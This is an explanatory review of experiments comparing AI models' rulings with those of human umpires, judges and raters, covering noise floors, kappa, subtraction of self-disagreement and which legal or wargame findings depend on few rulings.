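| Method | Who sets the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Rigid | The formula |
| Semi-rigid | A model, which starts from the formula's numbers, adjusts them if the arguments justify it, and gives its reasons |
| Free | A model, which treats the player's claimed chance as just another claim |
| Estimative | Four models from different developers, which rule separately, with the median used |

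The judges under the semi-rigid and free methods were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both methods gave them the same information.

Epstein's rigid method uses the player's own claim about the chance of success, whereas military tables normally rest on data that a player can't influence. A player who claims a 90 per cent chance gets a difficulty of 3, and each extra point in the action's favour can add 5 percentage points. The players claimed an average chance of 58.5 per cent, which the formula and modifiers together raised to 74.3 per cent. The rule never contradicts itself, but a boastful player could exploit it very easily.

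### The judges' noise floors

Epstein had both judges rule again on the same actions with the same dice. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed, with 95 per cent intervals from resampling whole games.

| Method | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) |
| Free | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |
| Increase | 13.0 points (9.5 to 16.4) | 7.4 points (3.4 to 11.6) |

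Both judges contradicted themselves more often when they set the difficulty without a rule. Opus did so in all nine games and Gemini in six, with the other three tied. Epstein had expected the effect to go in this direction, because a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. The experiment adds an estimate of its size.

A judge can be consistent without keeping to the formula. Under the semi-rigid method, Gemini kept the formula's difficulty in 93 per cent of its rulings and Opus in only 16 per cent, yet Opus had the lower noise floor, apparently because it adjusted the numbers in much the same way each time. Opus also changed only 5 per cent of the formula's outcomes, which again shows that rulings with different difficulties can often produce the same outcome when they share a die roll.

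Given these noise floors, Opus could match a fixed set of human outcomes at most 98.5 per cent of the time across two runs under the semi-rigid method, and at most 92 per cent under the free one. Its actual agreement might be far lower, because a judge can be consistently biased, as the judges that favoured one position were.

The repeat runs took place six weeks after the first ones, so model updates could have caused some of the changes. This probably matters little for Opus. Each of its repeats accidentally ran twice, which gave three runs in total, two of them on the same day. Under the free method, every pair of runs differed on 14 to 17 per cent of outcomes, including the two from the same day. Gemini has only one repeat and was a preview version that Google could change, so its figures are less certain.

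Other settings might give different noise floors. Epstein left the models' randomness at the providers' defaults and did not record what those settings were. The judges also saw less of the game state than a human umpire would, and Epstein suggests that more context might make their rulings more consistent.

### How to subtract a noise floor

Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5 per cent under the free one. Some of this disagreement is noise, because two runs of the same judge also differ, and they differ more under the free method. These figures alone therefore don't show that the choice of judge matters more than twice as much when the judge has more freedom.

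Epstein therefore subtracts the average of the two judges' noise floors. To see why this is the right amount, suppose that on some action, with the die roll fixed, one judge's ruling leads to success in a share p of its runs and the other's in a share q. If the runs are independent:

- two runs of the first judge differ with probability 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of the second judge differ with probability 2q(1 − q)
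- one run of each differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the judges' average noise floor (how often two runs of the same judge disagree) from the rate at which the two judges disagree with each other leaves (p − q)², where p and q are the rates at which each judge passes the action. The remainder is zero when those rates are equal. If one judge passes the action in 70 per cent of its runs and the other in 50 per cent, they disagree half the time, their average noise floor is 46 per cent, and the remainder is 4 percentage points.

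A fixed rule has no noise, so comparing a judge with it requires subtracting only half the judge's floor. When the judge's method changes, the floor is the average of the judge's floors under the two methods.

| Comparison | Outcomes changed | Floor | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus with Gemini, semi-rigid | 7.7% | 4.4% | 3.3 points |
| Opus with Gemini, free | 17.5% | 14.7% | 2.8 points |
| Semi-rigid with free, Opus | 13.8% | 9.4% | 4.4 points |
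| Semi-rigid with free, Gemini | 12.7% | 9.8% | 2.9 points |
| Formula with free Opus | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.5 points |
| Formula with free Gemini | 11.6% | 6.7% | 4.9 points |

After subtraction, the two judges differ by about 3 points under either method. Nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The interval for the free method, −0.5 to 5.9 points, includes zero, as did the stricter interval for the semi-rigid method. Epstein measured Opus's floor inside an agent program that had its own instructions and tools, but compared Opus with Gemini using direct calls to both models. Using that floor in the comparison therefore assumes that it is the same for direct calls.

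A remainder of 3 points may be larger than it sounds, because it is an average of squared differences. It could mean that the judges always give opposite outcomes on 3 per cent of actions and have identical success rates on the rest, or that their success rates differ by 17 percentage points on every action. Distinguishing these cases would require several repeat runs per action.

The same subtraction should apply when comparing a model with a person. If a human umpire and a free-ruling model disagreed on 15 per cent of outcomes, all of the disagreement could be noise. To find out, researchers would need to ask the umpire to rule on the same actions twice, far enough apart that the umpire had forgotten the first rulings.

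### Why the number of successes hides the changes

A designer who wanted to know whether a new referee was fair might compare how many actions succeed. Under the formula, 271 of the 378 did. Epstein's counts imply the following changes from the formula's outcomes:

| Adjudicator | Successes | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid, Opus | 258 | 3 | 16 | −13 |
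| Semi-rigid, Gemini | 279 | 13 | 5 | +8 |
| Free, Opus | 280 | 28 | 19 | +9 |
| Free, Gemini | 251 | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Panel of four models | 279 | 24 | 16 | +8 |

The panel changed 40 of the formula's outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8, to 279. Gemini under the semi-rigid method also had 279 successes but changed only 18 outcomes. Some of the panel's changes are probably noise, and Epstein did not repeat its rulings to find out how many.

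Kappa would reveal these changes. The panel and the formula agree on 338 of the 378 outcomes, or 89 per cent. Given their success rates, they would agree on 60 per cent by chance, so kappa is 0.73. An audit could also count the changes in each direction, since a changed outcome matters to the players even if another player's outcome changes the other way.

Average difficulties can also exaggerate the difference between two sets of rulings. The panel and the formula gave nearly the same average chance of success, 75.4 and 74.3 per cent, but the panel looks far more lenient on average difficulty alone, which was 5.9 for the panel and 9.3 for the formula. The formula's modifiers made its actions easier, while the panel's rulings had no modifier.

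Epstein found the same problem within the panel. On one action, the four models gave these rulings:

| Difficulty | Modifier | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3 | 11 | 50% |
| 11 | +3 | 8 | 65% |
| 17 | +9 | 8 | 65% |
| 12 | +6 | 6 | 75% |

The second and third models gave the action exactly the same chance of success, even though the difficulties they set, 11 and 17, are far apart. Epstein therefore converted each ruling into a chance of success before taking the median. A comparison between a model and a human game master needs the same conversion whenever either can adjust both numbers in a ruling.

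### How many rulings a finding depends on

Epstein's consultancy had already published four findings from the exercise, based on the formula's rulings. Epstein counted how many rulings each finding depended on, then checked whether the event it described would have happened in each game under the other adjudicators. The table shows how many of the nine games included each event. The first runs cover six adjudicators, including a second setup of semi-rigid Opus, and the repeat runs cover four.

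| Finding | Rulings behind it | Formula | First runs | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the old ones' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
| Investigators point out that an AI's recorded reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

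The finding about the release condition was the same in every adjudicator's first run, and only one repeat run changed it, in one game. The finding about the next generation of agents changed under four of the six adjudicators. It also changed in every repeat run, with the number of games in which agents resumed the work rising for one judge and falling for the other three. If the consultancy had used free-ruling Gemini, it would have reported that agents resumed the work in either eight or seven of the nine games, depending on the run.

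The release condition requires a running total to reach a threshold, so changes to rulings in opposite directions can cancel out. If 19 of the 190 rulings changed at random, the net change would typically be about four rulings. The finding about the next generation of agents depends on one specific action succeeding, so a single changed ruling can reverse it.

Epstein suggests, as a hypothesis based on four findings, counting the rulings behind any conclusion before debating which judge is best. The count is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't fully explain the pattern. The finding about recorded reasoning rests on even fewer rulings, 11, yet it never moved by more than one game. It must also matter how close each action is to failing and how far a running total is above its threshold.

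These results also assume that players would have acted the same way after different outcomes. In a live game, a player whose action failed might try something else, which could offset the effect of a changed ruling or make it larger.

### Confidence and disagreement as warning signs

If judges could flag their uncertain rulings, a game could send those actions to a person. Epstein tested two possible signals of uncertainty, and neither worked.

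The first was disagreement within the panel. Epstein predicted that outcomes would change more often when the four models gave widely different chances of success. The panel's outcome differed from the formula's in 9.1 per cent of actions where the models were closest, 10.9 per cent of those in the middle and 10.5 per cent where they were furthest apart. The correlation between the spread of the models' estimates and a change in outcome was 0.02.

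Epstein concludes that the spread doesn't show where the panel is unstable, but this test measured departures from the formula. The formula relies on the player's claim, so the panel could depart from it even when all four models confidently reject the same exaggerated claim. Testing whether the spread predicts changes when the panel rules again would require repeat runs.

The second signal was the models' reported confidence. Each panel member could answer "not sure", an option borrowed from Mouat's voting methods, in which many such votes mark a result as important and divisive. No member chose it in any of their 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence any member reported was 0.56, above the 0.4 that would have counted as unsure, and the average was 0.76. But when Opus and Gemini ruled twice under the same instructions as the panel members, about one outcome in seven changed.

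Stated confidence may be a worse guide than the probabilities that typed decision models calculate, which did help predict changed verdicts in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues.

### The missing human rulings

Epstein's experiment contains no human rulings, so it can show that a judge ruled inconsistently but not which of its two rulings was better. The semi-rigid method made both judges more consistent, but the formula it started from may still have been wrong. Every adjudicator gave the actions a higher average chance of success than the players had claimed, between 67 and 77 per cent compared with 58.5. This could mean that the judges were too lenient or the scripted players too modest.

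Epstein runs the platform that produced the exercise and founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs wargames and tabletop exercises, so Epstein could benefit commercially if more people adopted these methods. The paper declares this interest and reports that the prediction about the panel's spread failed. Outsiders can ask for the rulings and analysis scripts, but the software that runs the exercise is not public. A second exercise from the same series was due to test whether the results held up, but Epstein had not yet run it.

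Epstein also planned an audit in which two wargamers would rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings, but had not carried it out when the paper appeared. If a model agreed with a wargamer on 85 per cent of the 40 rulings, the margin of error would be about ±11 percentage points, even if the rulings were independent. An audit this small could reveal a large gap between the models and the wargamers, but could not show which of the two model judges agrees with the wargamers more.

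## Model rulings compared with those of professional judges

Epstein's exercise has no human rulings, but several experiments on courts do. A judge, like an umpire, reads arguments from both sides, applies rules that may be loosely worded, reaches a verdict and gives reasons. In these experiments, real judges decide an invented case from a realistic file, and the researchers randomly vary a few facts between judges. Some of these facts are legally relevant and others are not. If researchers give a model the same files, they can measure how often it agrees with the judges and compare which facts influence the model's rulings and the judges' rulings.

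Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to generalise to real courts, because lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. Novices may likewise be a poor substitute for experienced game masters as a human baseline.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal modelled on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. He appealed, arguing that he had not specifically directed his support towards those crimes.

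The experiment varied the precedent and the description of the general, giving four versions of the case. Some judges received a precedent (an earlier decision by the same tribunal) holding that the offence does not require specific direction, which supports the conviction. The others received one holding that it does, which supports reversal. The general either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later conduct was meant to be legally irrelevant.

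Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students, in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). For *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, 25 times in each version. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| General | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
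|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The students and GPT-4o upheld the general's conviction less often when the precedent supported reversal, and the general's character made little difference. The judges upheld the conviction in 56 per cent of cases with a sympathetic general and 93 per cent of cases with an unsympathetic one, and they did not follow the precedent. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had expected the precedent to matter more than the general's character.

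Legal scholars call the first way of deciding formalism, which means applying the rules and precedents whatever the result. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own sense of a fair outcome. The judges' rulings look more like what the realists describe.

Most of the gap between the judges and GPT-4o comes from the first row. The rates imply that only ten judges decided that version, and six of them reversed the conviction. The gap in the other three rows is 3 to 16 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The judges were more likely to uphold the sympathetic general's conviction when the precedent favored him, which neither formalism nor sympathy explains. Still, Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent, so the lack of effect here is probably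 not due to the small sample.

Percent agreement would barely reveal the difference between the judges and GPT-4o. At these rates, averaged over the four versions, two judges would agree with each other 72 per cent of the time, and a judge would agree with GPT-4o 68 per cent. Even in the first row, the figures are 47 and 40 per cent, because the judges were so divided. But replacing the judges with GPT-4o would cut the sympathetic general's chance of winning that appeal from 60 per cent to zero.

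Comparing written reasons would also have missed the difference. No judge, student or run of GPT-4o mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 per cent of its rulings and the judges in 61 per cent of theirs, although precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' verdicts. Three of the 31 judges recorded a reversal even though their reasons supported the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn corrected those verdicts, and the table uses the corrected data. Without the correction, these slips would have counted as real disagreement with the model.

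GPT-4o was not very consistent either. Posner and Saran gave each run a fixed seed, a number meant to make the model's random choices repeatable. When they later reran the same seeds, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. Given how often the model reached each verdict, unrelated runs would differ about 20 per cent of the time, so the seeds seem to have had little effect.

### Other models and other prompts

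Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or randomness settings. In 12 of these, the model's rates were closer to the students' than to the judges'. GPT-4o's rates differed from the judges' by an average of 21 points and from the students' by 11, but Gemini 3 Pro was far from both groups, with average gaps of about 59 and 33 points. A model that followed the precedent every time would be about 58 points from the judges and 35 from the students, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed it almost every time. The students followed the precedent much less strictly, and upheld about 60 per cent of convictions even when it supported reversal.

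GPT-4.1 was the exception. Its rates were within 7 points of the judges' on average at one randomness setting, but 25 points away at the other, where the model tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported. Because the match depends so much on this setting, it is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 rules like a judge.

Some of the newer models responded to sympathy. Of the eight repeats in which the model read the whole file, three favoured the sympathetic general and one favoured the unsympathetic one. GPT-4o could not fit the whole file into its input, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. The summaries can't be why it ignored the cues about the general's character, because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. *Judge AI* gives these details, but it also suggests that summarising probably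 removed the cues.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges:

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Result | Average gap from judges |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the appeal (original) | Precedent mattered, sympathy did not | 21 points |
| Predict how 25 judges would vote | 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version | 23 points |
| Take sympathy into account, as real judges often do | Neither precedent nor sympathy mattered | 18 points |
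| Assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar | Both mattered | 22 points |

The instruction to consider sympathy produced the smallest gap because it led GPT-4o to stop following the precedent, which the judges had not followed either. The model did not become more sympathetic; it mentioned the general's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. A designer who chose prompts by their agreement with people could easily select one like this and wrongly believe that the model had learned to consider the same factors as people.

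The scholar prompt is harder to interpret. *Judge AI* presents it as the one success because it made GPT-4o sensitive to sympathy. But the paper says GPT-4o became more likely to endorse the *sympathetic* general's conviction, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Either this description contains an error or the prompt moved the model in the wrong direction.

GPT-4o could describe legal realism but did not apply it when deciding a case. Posner and Saran had it read a classic legal thought experiment in which five fictional judges follow different legal philosophies. It predicted that, in the sympathetic general's case, two of the judges would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to decide the case itself using each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it gave policy reasons for following the precedent.

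### A car accident under two states' laws

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a dispute more typical of their work than an international war-crimes appeal. A woman was seriously injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

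The experiment varied three things, which gave eight versions:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived.
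- The accident happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character.

In *Silicon Formalism*, which a law journal accepted in October 2026, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials and ran each version 25 times. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a clear sympathy effect, so the table combines the versions that differ only in who was sympathetic.

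| Court | Accident in | Friends lived in | Correct by the design | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

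GPT-5 reached the outcome that the study's design counts as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 per cent. The 200 runs are repeats of one model on eight versions of one case, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate cases would be. But GPT-5 applied the right state's law in every version, including those in which sympathy or an urge to compensate the victim favoured the opposite outcome.

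GPT-5 was always correct by the study's standard, so it agreed with the judges exactly when they were correct too. This happened in 52 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Kappa is 0.02, so anyone who tested GPT-5 by its agreement with these judges would conclude that its rulings were unrelated to theirs, although it made no errors by the study's standard.

A model that always answered "Nebraska" without reading the file would have agreed with 42 of the 61 judges, or 69 per cent. That is 17 points higher than GPT-5, but only because most of the judges avoided the cap. Agreement among the judges was low too. Based on the counts for the eight versions, two judges who decided the same version would agree about 58 per cent of the time.

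The judges' 52 per cent also depends on how many of them sat in each court. They were correct 77 per cent of the time in Wyoming and 46 per cent in South Dakota, where 48 of the 61 sat. If all eight versions counted equally, as they do in the models' figures, the judges' figure would be 61 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro was also correct in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92 per cent and GPT-4o in 90 per cent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were each correct in 50 per cent, which is 2 points below the judges' raw figure and 11 points below their equally weighted one.

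### Errors or discretion

If the study's expected answers are right, GPT-5 is the better adjudicator. The judges' written reasons give this view some support. In South Dakota, 26 judges did not give the expected answer, and 14 of them wrote that the two friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away after the accident, but the standard depends on where people lived when it happened. Those judges misapplied it, perhaps because they were short of time.

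The other view is that the judges were using discretion that the standard allows. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to weigh, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Posner and Saran doubt that it permits only one answer here. They quote a judge who chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there, and they are not sure this was wrong.

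If all 12 of the South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer without making that mistake were within their discretion, the judges' rulings would have been acceptable in 44 of 61 cases, or 72 per cent. GPT-5 would still be well ahead, but the number of departures that need excusing in South Dakota would be halved. Agreement between GPT-5 and the judges would stay at 52 per cent, because two acceptable rulings can still differ.

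Posner and Saran suggest that many judges wanted the victim to receive full compensation and that the loose standard let them justify it. The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the design called for it in 46 per cent. A 2021 draft by Klerman and Spamann had already noted this preference. In Wyoming, two judges avoided the cap by invoking a public-policy exception. But the preference can't explain every departure from the expected answer, because 10 of the 29 judges who departed from it imposed the cap when they should not have.

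None of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it in their reasons. GPT-4o made the same error 21 times and cited Nebraska's lack of a cap in seven of those rulings. The written reasons don't show whether the cap influenced the judges, who may not have been thinking about it or may have known they shouldn't write it down.

*Judge AI* offers another argument for preferring the human judges. GPT-4o ruled like the law students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge. This argument assumes that experience improves the habit in which the two groups differ. Experience may teach judges both when a rule produces an injustice and how to justify the outcome they already wanted. Posner and Saran admit that there is no objective standard for deciding which rulings were better. They suggest that models might handle low-stakes disputes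 in which rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

The second experiment also can't show whether judges follow firm rules more closely than loose standards, because Wyoming and South Dakota differ both in how firm their law is and in which state's law it favours. A judge who ignored both states' doctrines and always applied the law of the place of the accident would appear to follow the law every time in Wyoming and never in South Dakota. GPT-4.1 instead always chose the law of the state where the friends lived, so it was correct in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming one. Separating the two explanations would require testing a firm rule that favours the friends' home state and a loose standard that favours the place of the accident. With only 13 judges in Wyoming, the evidence for a difference is weak in any case, as Klerman and Spamann acknowledge.

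Which view suits a referee depends on the game's rules. If a wargame's rulebook fixes the range of a missile, an umpire who extends it for a likeable team does a worse job than GPT-5 would. But the instruction to call for a roll when an attempt has a chance of failing is closer to South Dakota's standard. A model that always resolves it the same way would be consistent, but it might be reading a fixed rule into wording that leaves the decision to the game master. In a summary of their experiment, Spamann and Klerman write that critics of such standards in American law worry that the standards let judges decide in biased ways. Players could make the same complaint about a lenient game master.

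### Reasoning in human rights cases

Both experiments compared verdicts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning behind verdicts, using recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 received the Court's summary of the facts, wrote its own assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

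GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the Court's verdict in 77 to 82 per cent of the 22 cases in the main comparison, depending on the prompt. Predicting a violation every time would also have scored 77 per cent. The quality of the model's reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether its prediction was right.

In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction, partly because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 followed the expected steps but missed this practical point. An umpire relies on the same sort of knowledge to judge whether a guard has time to search every cart at a gate.

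Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated GPT-5.4's reasoning against the Court's. The models agreed with one another more than the students did on how thoroughly it handled each step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

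The low alpha overstates the students' disagreement, because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time.

The students' inconsistency also limits how well any judge could match them. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores have in common would be expected to correlate with their average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two-thirds of that. The models may well share a standard that the students lack, but the weak correlations alone are not enough evidence to conclude that they do.

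The models' closer agreement did not extend to every quality. On whether the reasoning was concise, alpha was 0.08 among the models and 0.11 among the students. Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores about half a point below the students' average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave scores nearly half a point above it. People and models agreed much better on the coarser question of how the three prompts ranked. Both groups put them in the same order, with the prompt that spelled out the Court's four steps first.

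## Where model and human rulings diverge

A model can agree with a game master on most actions and still rule very differently on one kind, such as attempts to talk a guard into opening a gate. The simplest way to find such a group is to split the four counts of verdicts by type of action. Here is an invented set of 200 rulings:

| Type of action | Both allow | Both refuse | Only the human allows | Only the model allows | Agreement |
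|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical feats | 60 | 35 | 3 | 2 | 95% |
| Locks and machinery | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| Persuasion | 16 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 60% |
| All | 96 | 74 | 17 | 13 | 85% |

The model and the human agree on 85 per cent of all 200 rulings (kappa 0.70), but on only 60 per cent of those about persuasion (kappa 0.20). The 30 disagreements split 17 to 13 on which of the two is stricter, so the model looks about as strict as the human overall. However, the model is stricter in all five disagreements about locks and machinery.

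The low figure for persuasion may not be the model's fault, because game masters may disagree about persuasion too. To find out, a second game master has to rule on the same actions, and the model has to rule on them again. Suppose they get these results:

| Type of action | Model and human disagree | Two humans disagree | Two runs of the model disagree | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical feats | 5% | 5% | 3% | 1 point |
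| Locks and machinery | 10% | 2% | 4% | 7 points |
| Persuasion | 40% | 38% | 30% | 6 points |

The remainder is the first figure minus the average of the other two, as in Epstein's comparison of two model judges. It is again an average squared difference, here between the share of game masters who would allow an action and the share of the model's runs that allow it.

The model and game masters disagree most often about persuasion, but game masters disagree with each other almost as often. On locks and machinery, the model agrees with game masters 90 per cent of the time, but it disagrees with them five times as often as they disagree with each other, so this group is the one to examine first.

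A remainder is harder to interpret when people disagree with each other. If 70 per cent of game masters would ask for a roll and the model always asks for one, the remainder is 9 points, even though the model always gives the most common verdict.

Disagreement rates are also unreliable for types of action with few rulings. Five disagreements in 50 rulings are compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 21 per cent. Anyone who checks twenty types will probably find one whose rate looks high by chance, so it is safer to choose the types in advance or to check a suspicious type on new actions.

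### Sorting actions by how much people disagree

Sorting actions by how much people disagreed about them can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two game masters rule yes or no on 100 actions, and an analyst keeps only the actions on which they disagreed, so their agreement on those actions is zero. A coin toss would match one of the two every time. It would therefore agree with each of them half the time on average, and would appear more reliable than either.

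He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect using short summaries of computer code, whose content three people had rated from 1 to 5. Where all three gave different scores, their agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median score was 0.41 to 0.45. The researchers then put one of the three people in the model's place and sorted the summaries by whether the other two disagreed. That person's agreement score was higher than the other two's by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

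The solution is to have one group of people sort the items and a different group provide the comparison. On descriptions of code changes that six raters disagreed about, GPT-4's agreement score was 0.24 higher than people's when rating how well the description explained the reason for the change. The lead shrank to 0.06 when each person, like the model, was compared with the pooled score of other people, and to 0.03 when separate raters did the sorting.

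Selecting the summaries on which people agree makes the models look worse by comparison. On summaries where all three people gave the same content score, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 with that score. The people's alpha is 1 because these summaries were selected for their agreement, and a fourth person would not have matched them perfectly either.

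Models tend to disagree with people on the same items that people disagree on among themselves, even when the model is compared with someone whose answers weren't used to identify those items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people and 13 models classify texts from 14 political science studies. They sorted the texts by whether two of the people agreed and compared each model with the third. In the studies where people were fairly consistent, the models' average agreement with the third person was about 0.89 on texts the other two agreed on and 0.66 on those they disagreed on.

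### Unclear criteria

People and models may disagree about an item because the question is vague. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Experts and models each supplied 3,150 ratings, and crowdworkers supplied 2,844. The ratings covered 21 qualities from four sets of criteria, with 50 conversations for each set. The table shows weighted kappas for some of these qualities.

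| What the raters judged | Experts with one another | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.37–0.47 | 0.59 |
| Relevance of the replies | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less when they had to infer what the supporter meant or how the other person felt. The model mostly followed the same pattern. Across the 21 qualities, its agreement with experts correlated at 0.67 with the experts' agreement with one another. For crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17.

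A median is easier to match than one expert's rating, so the 0.59 for paraphrasing does not show that Gemini judged it better than the experts did. On relevance and dismissed emotions, Gemini scored lower than the experts despite this advantage, so vague criteria can't fully explain those two results. With 50 conversations, however, a few ratings could change them noticeably.

To test whether vague criteria cause disagreement, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and guidance on mixed cases to one of their 14 tasks. Alpha among the three human raters rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions. The raters were the researchers, who had written the new rules and already seen the texts, which may have inflated their improvement. Most of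 the recent models also improved, without either advantage.

A game designer could do the same with the wet wall. "Ask for a roll if a trained climber would fall at least one time in ten" leaves less room for disagreement than "ask for a roll if there is a chance of failing". A more specific rule would not help where game masters deliberately leave several rulings open.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

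Two adjudicators may rank actions in the same order but differ on how good an attempt must be to succeed. In nearly all their disagreements, the stricter one then fails an attempt that the other passes.

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions about South Korean fire-safety law, then grade its own answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers also graded the answers, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

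| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model and the human adjudicators agreed in 88.3 per cent of cases (a kappa of about 0.74). The model was stricter in 12 of every 13 disagreements, although it was grading its own work. It rejected 15 per cent of the answers that people accepted.

Chae and colleagues first explain the disagreement by suggesting that GPT-4o rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. But when they analysed examples, they found that it mostly rejected answers with more detail than a short official reply. Either way, GPT-4o seems to have penalised differences from the official reply that people considered harmless.

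Thresholds can also differ because only one side applies a particular rule. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model and a person labelled 521 fields of bibliographic references, such as titles and identifiers, and disagreed on 102. Splitting the disagreements by field revealed two systematic causes, one of which was references that gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published article's. The person called this a partial match, because both are versions of the same work, while the model labelled it more harshly.

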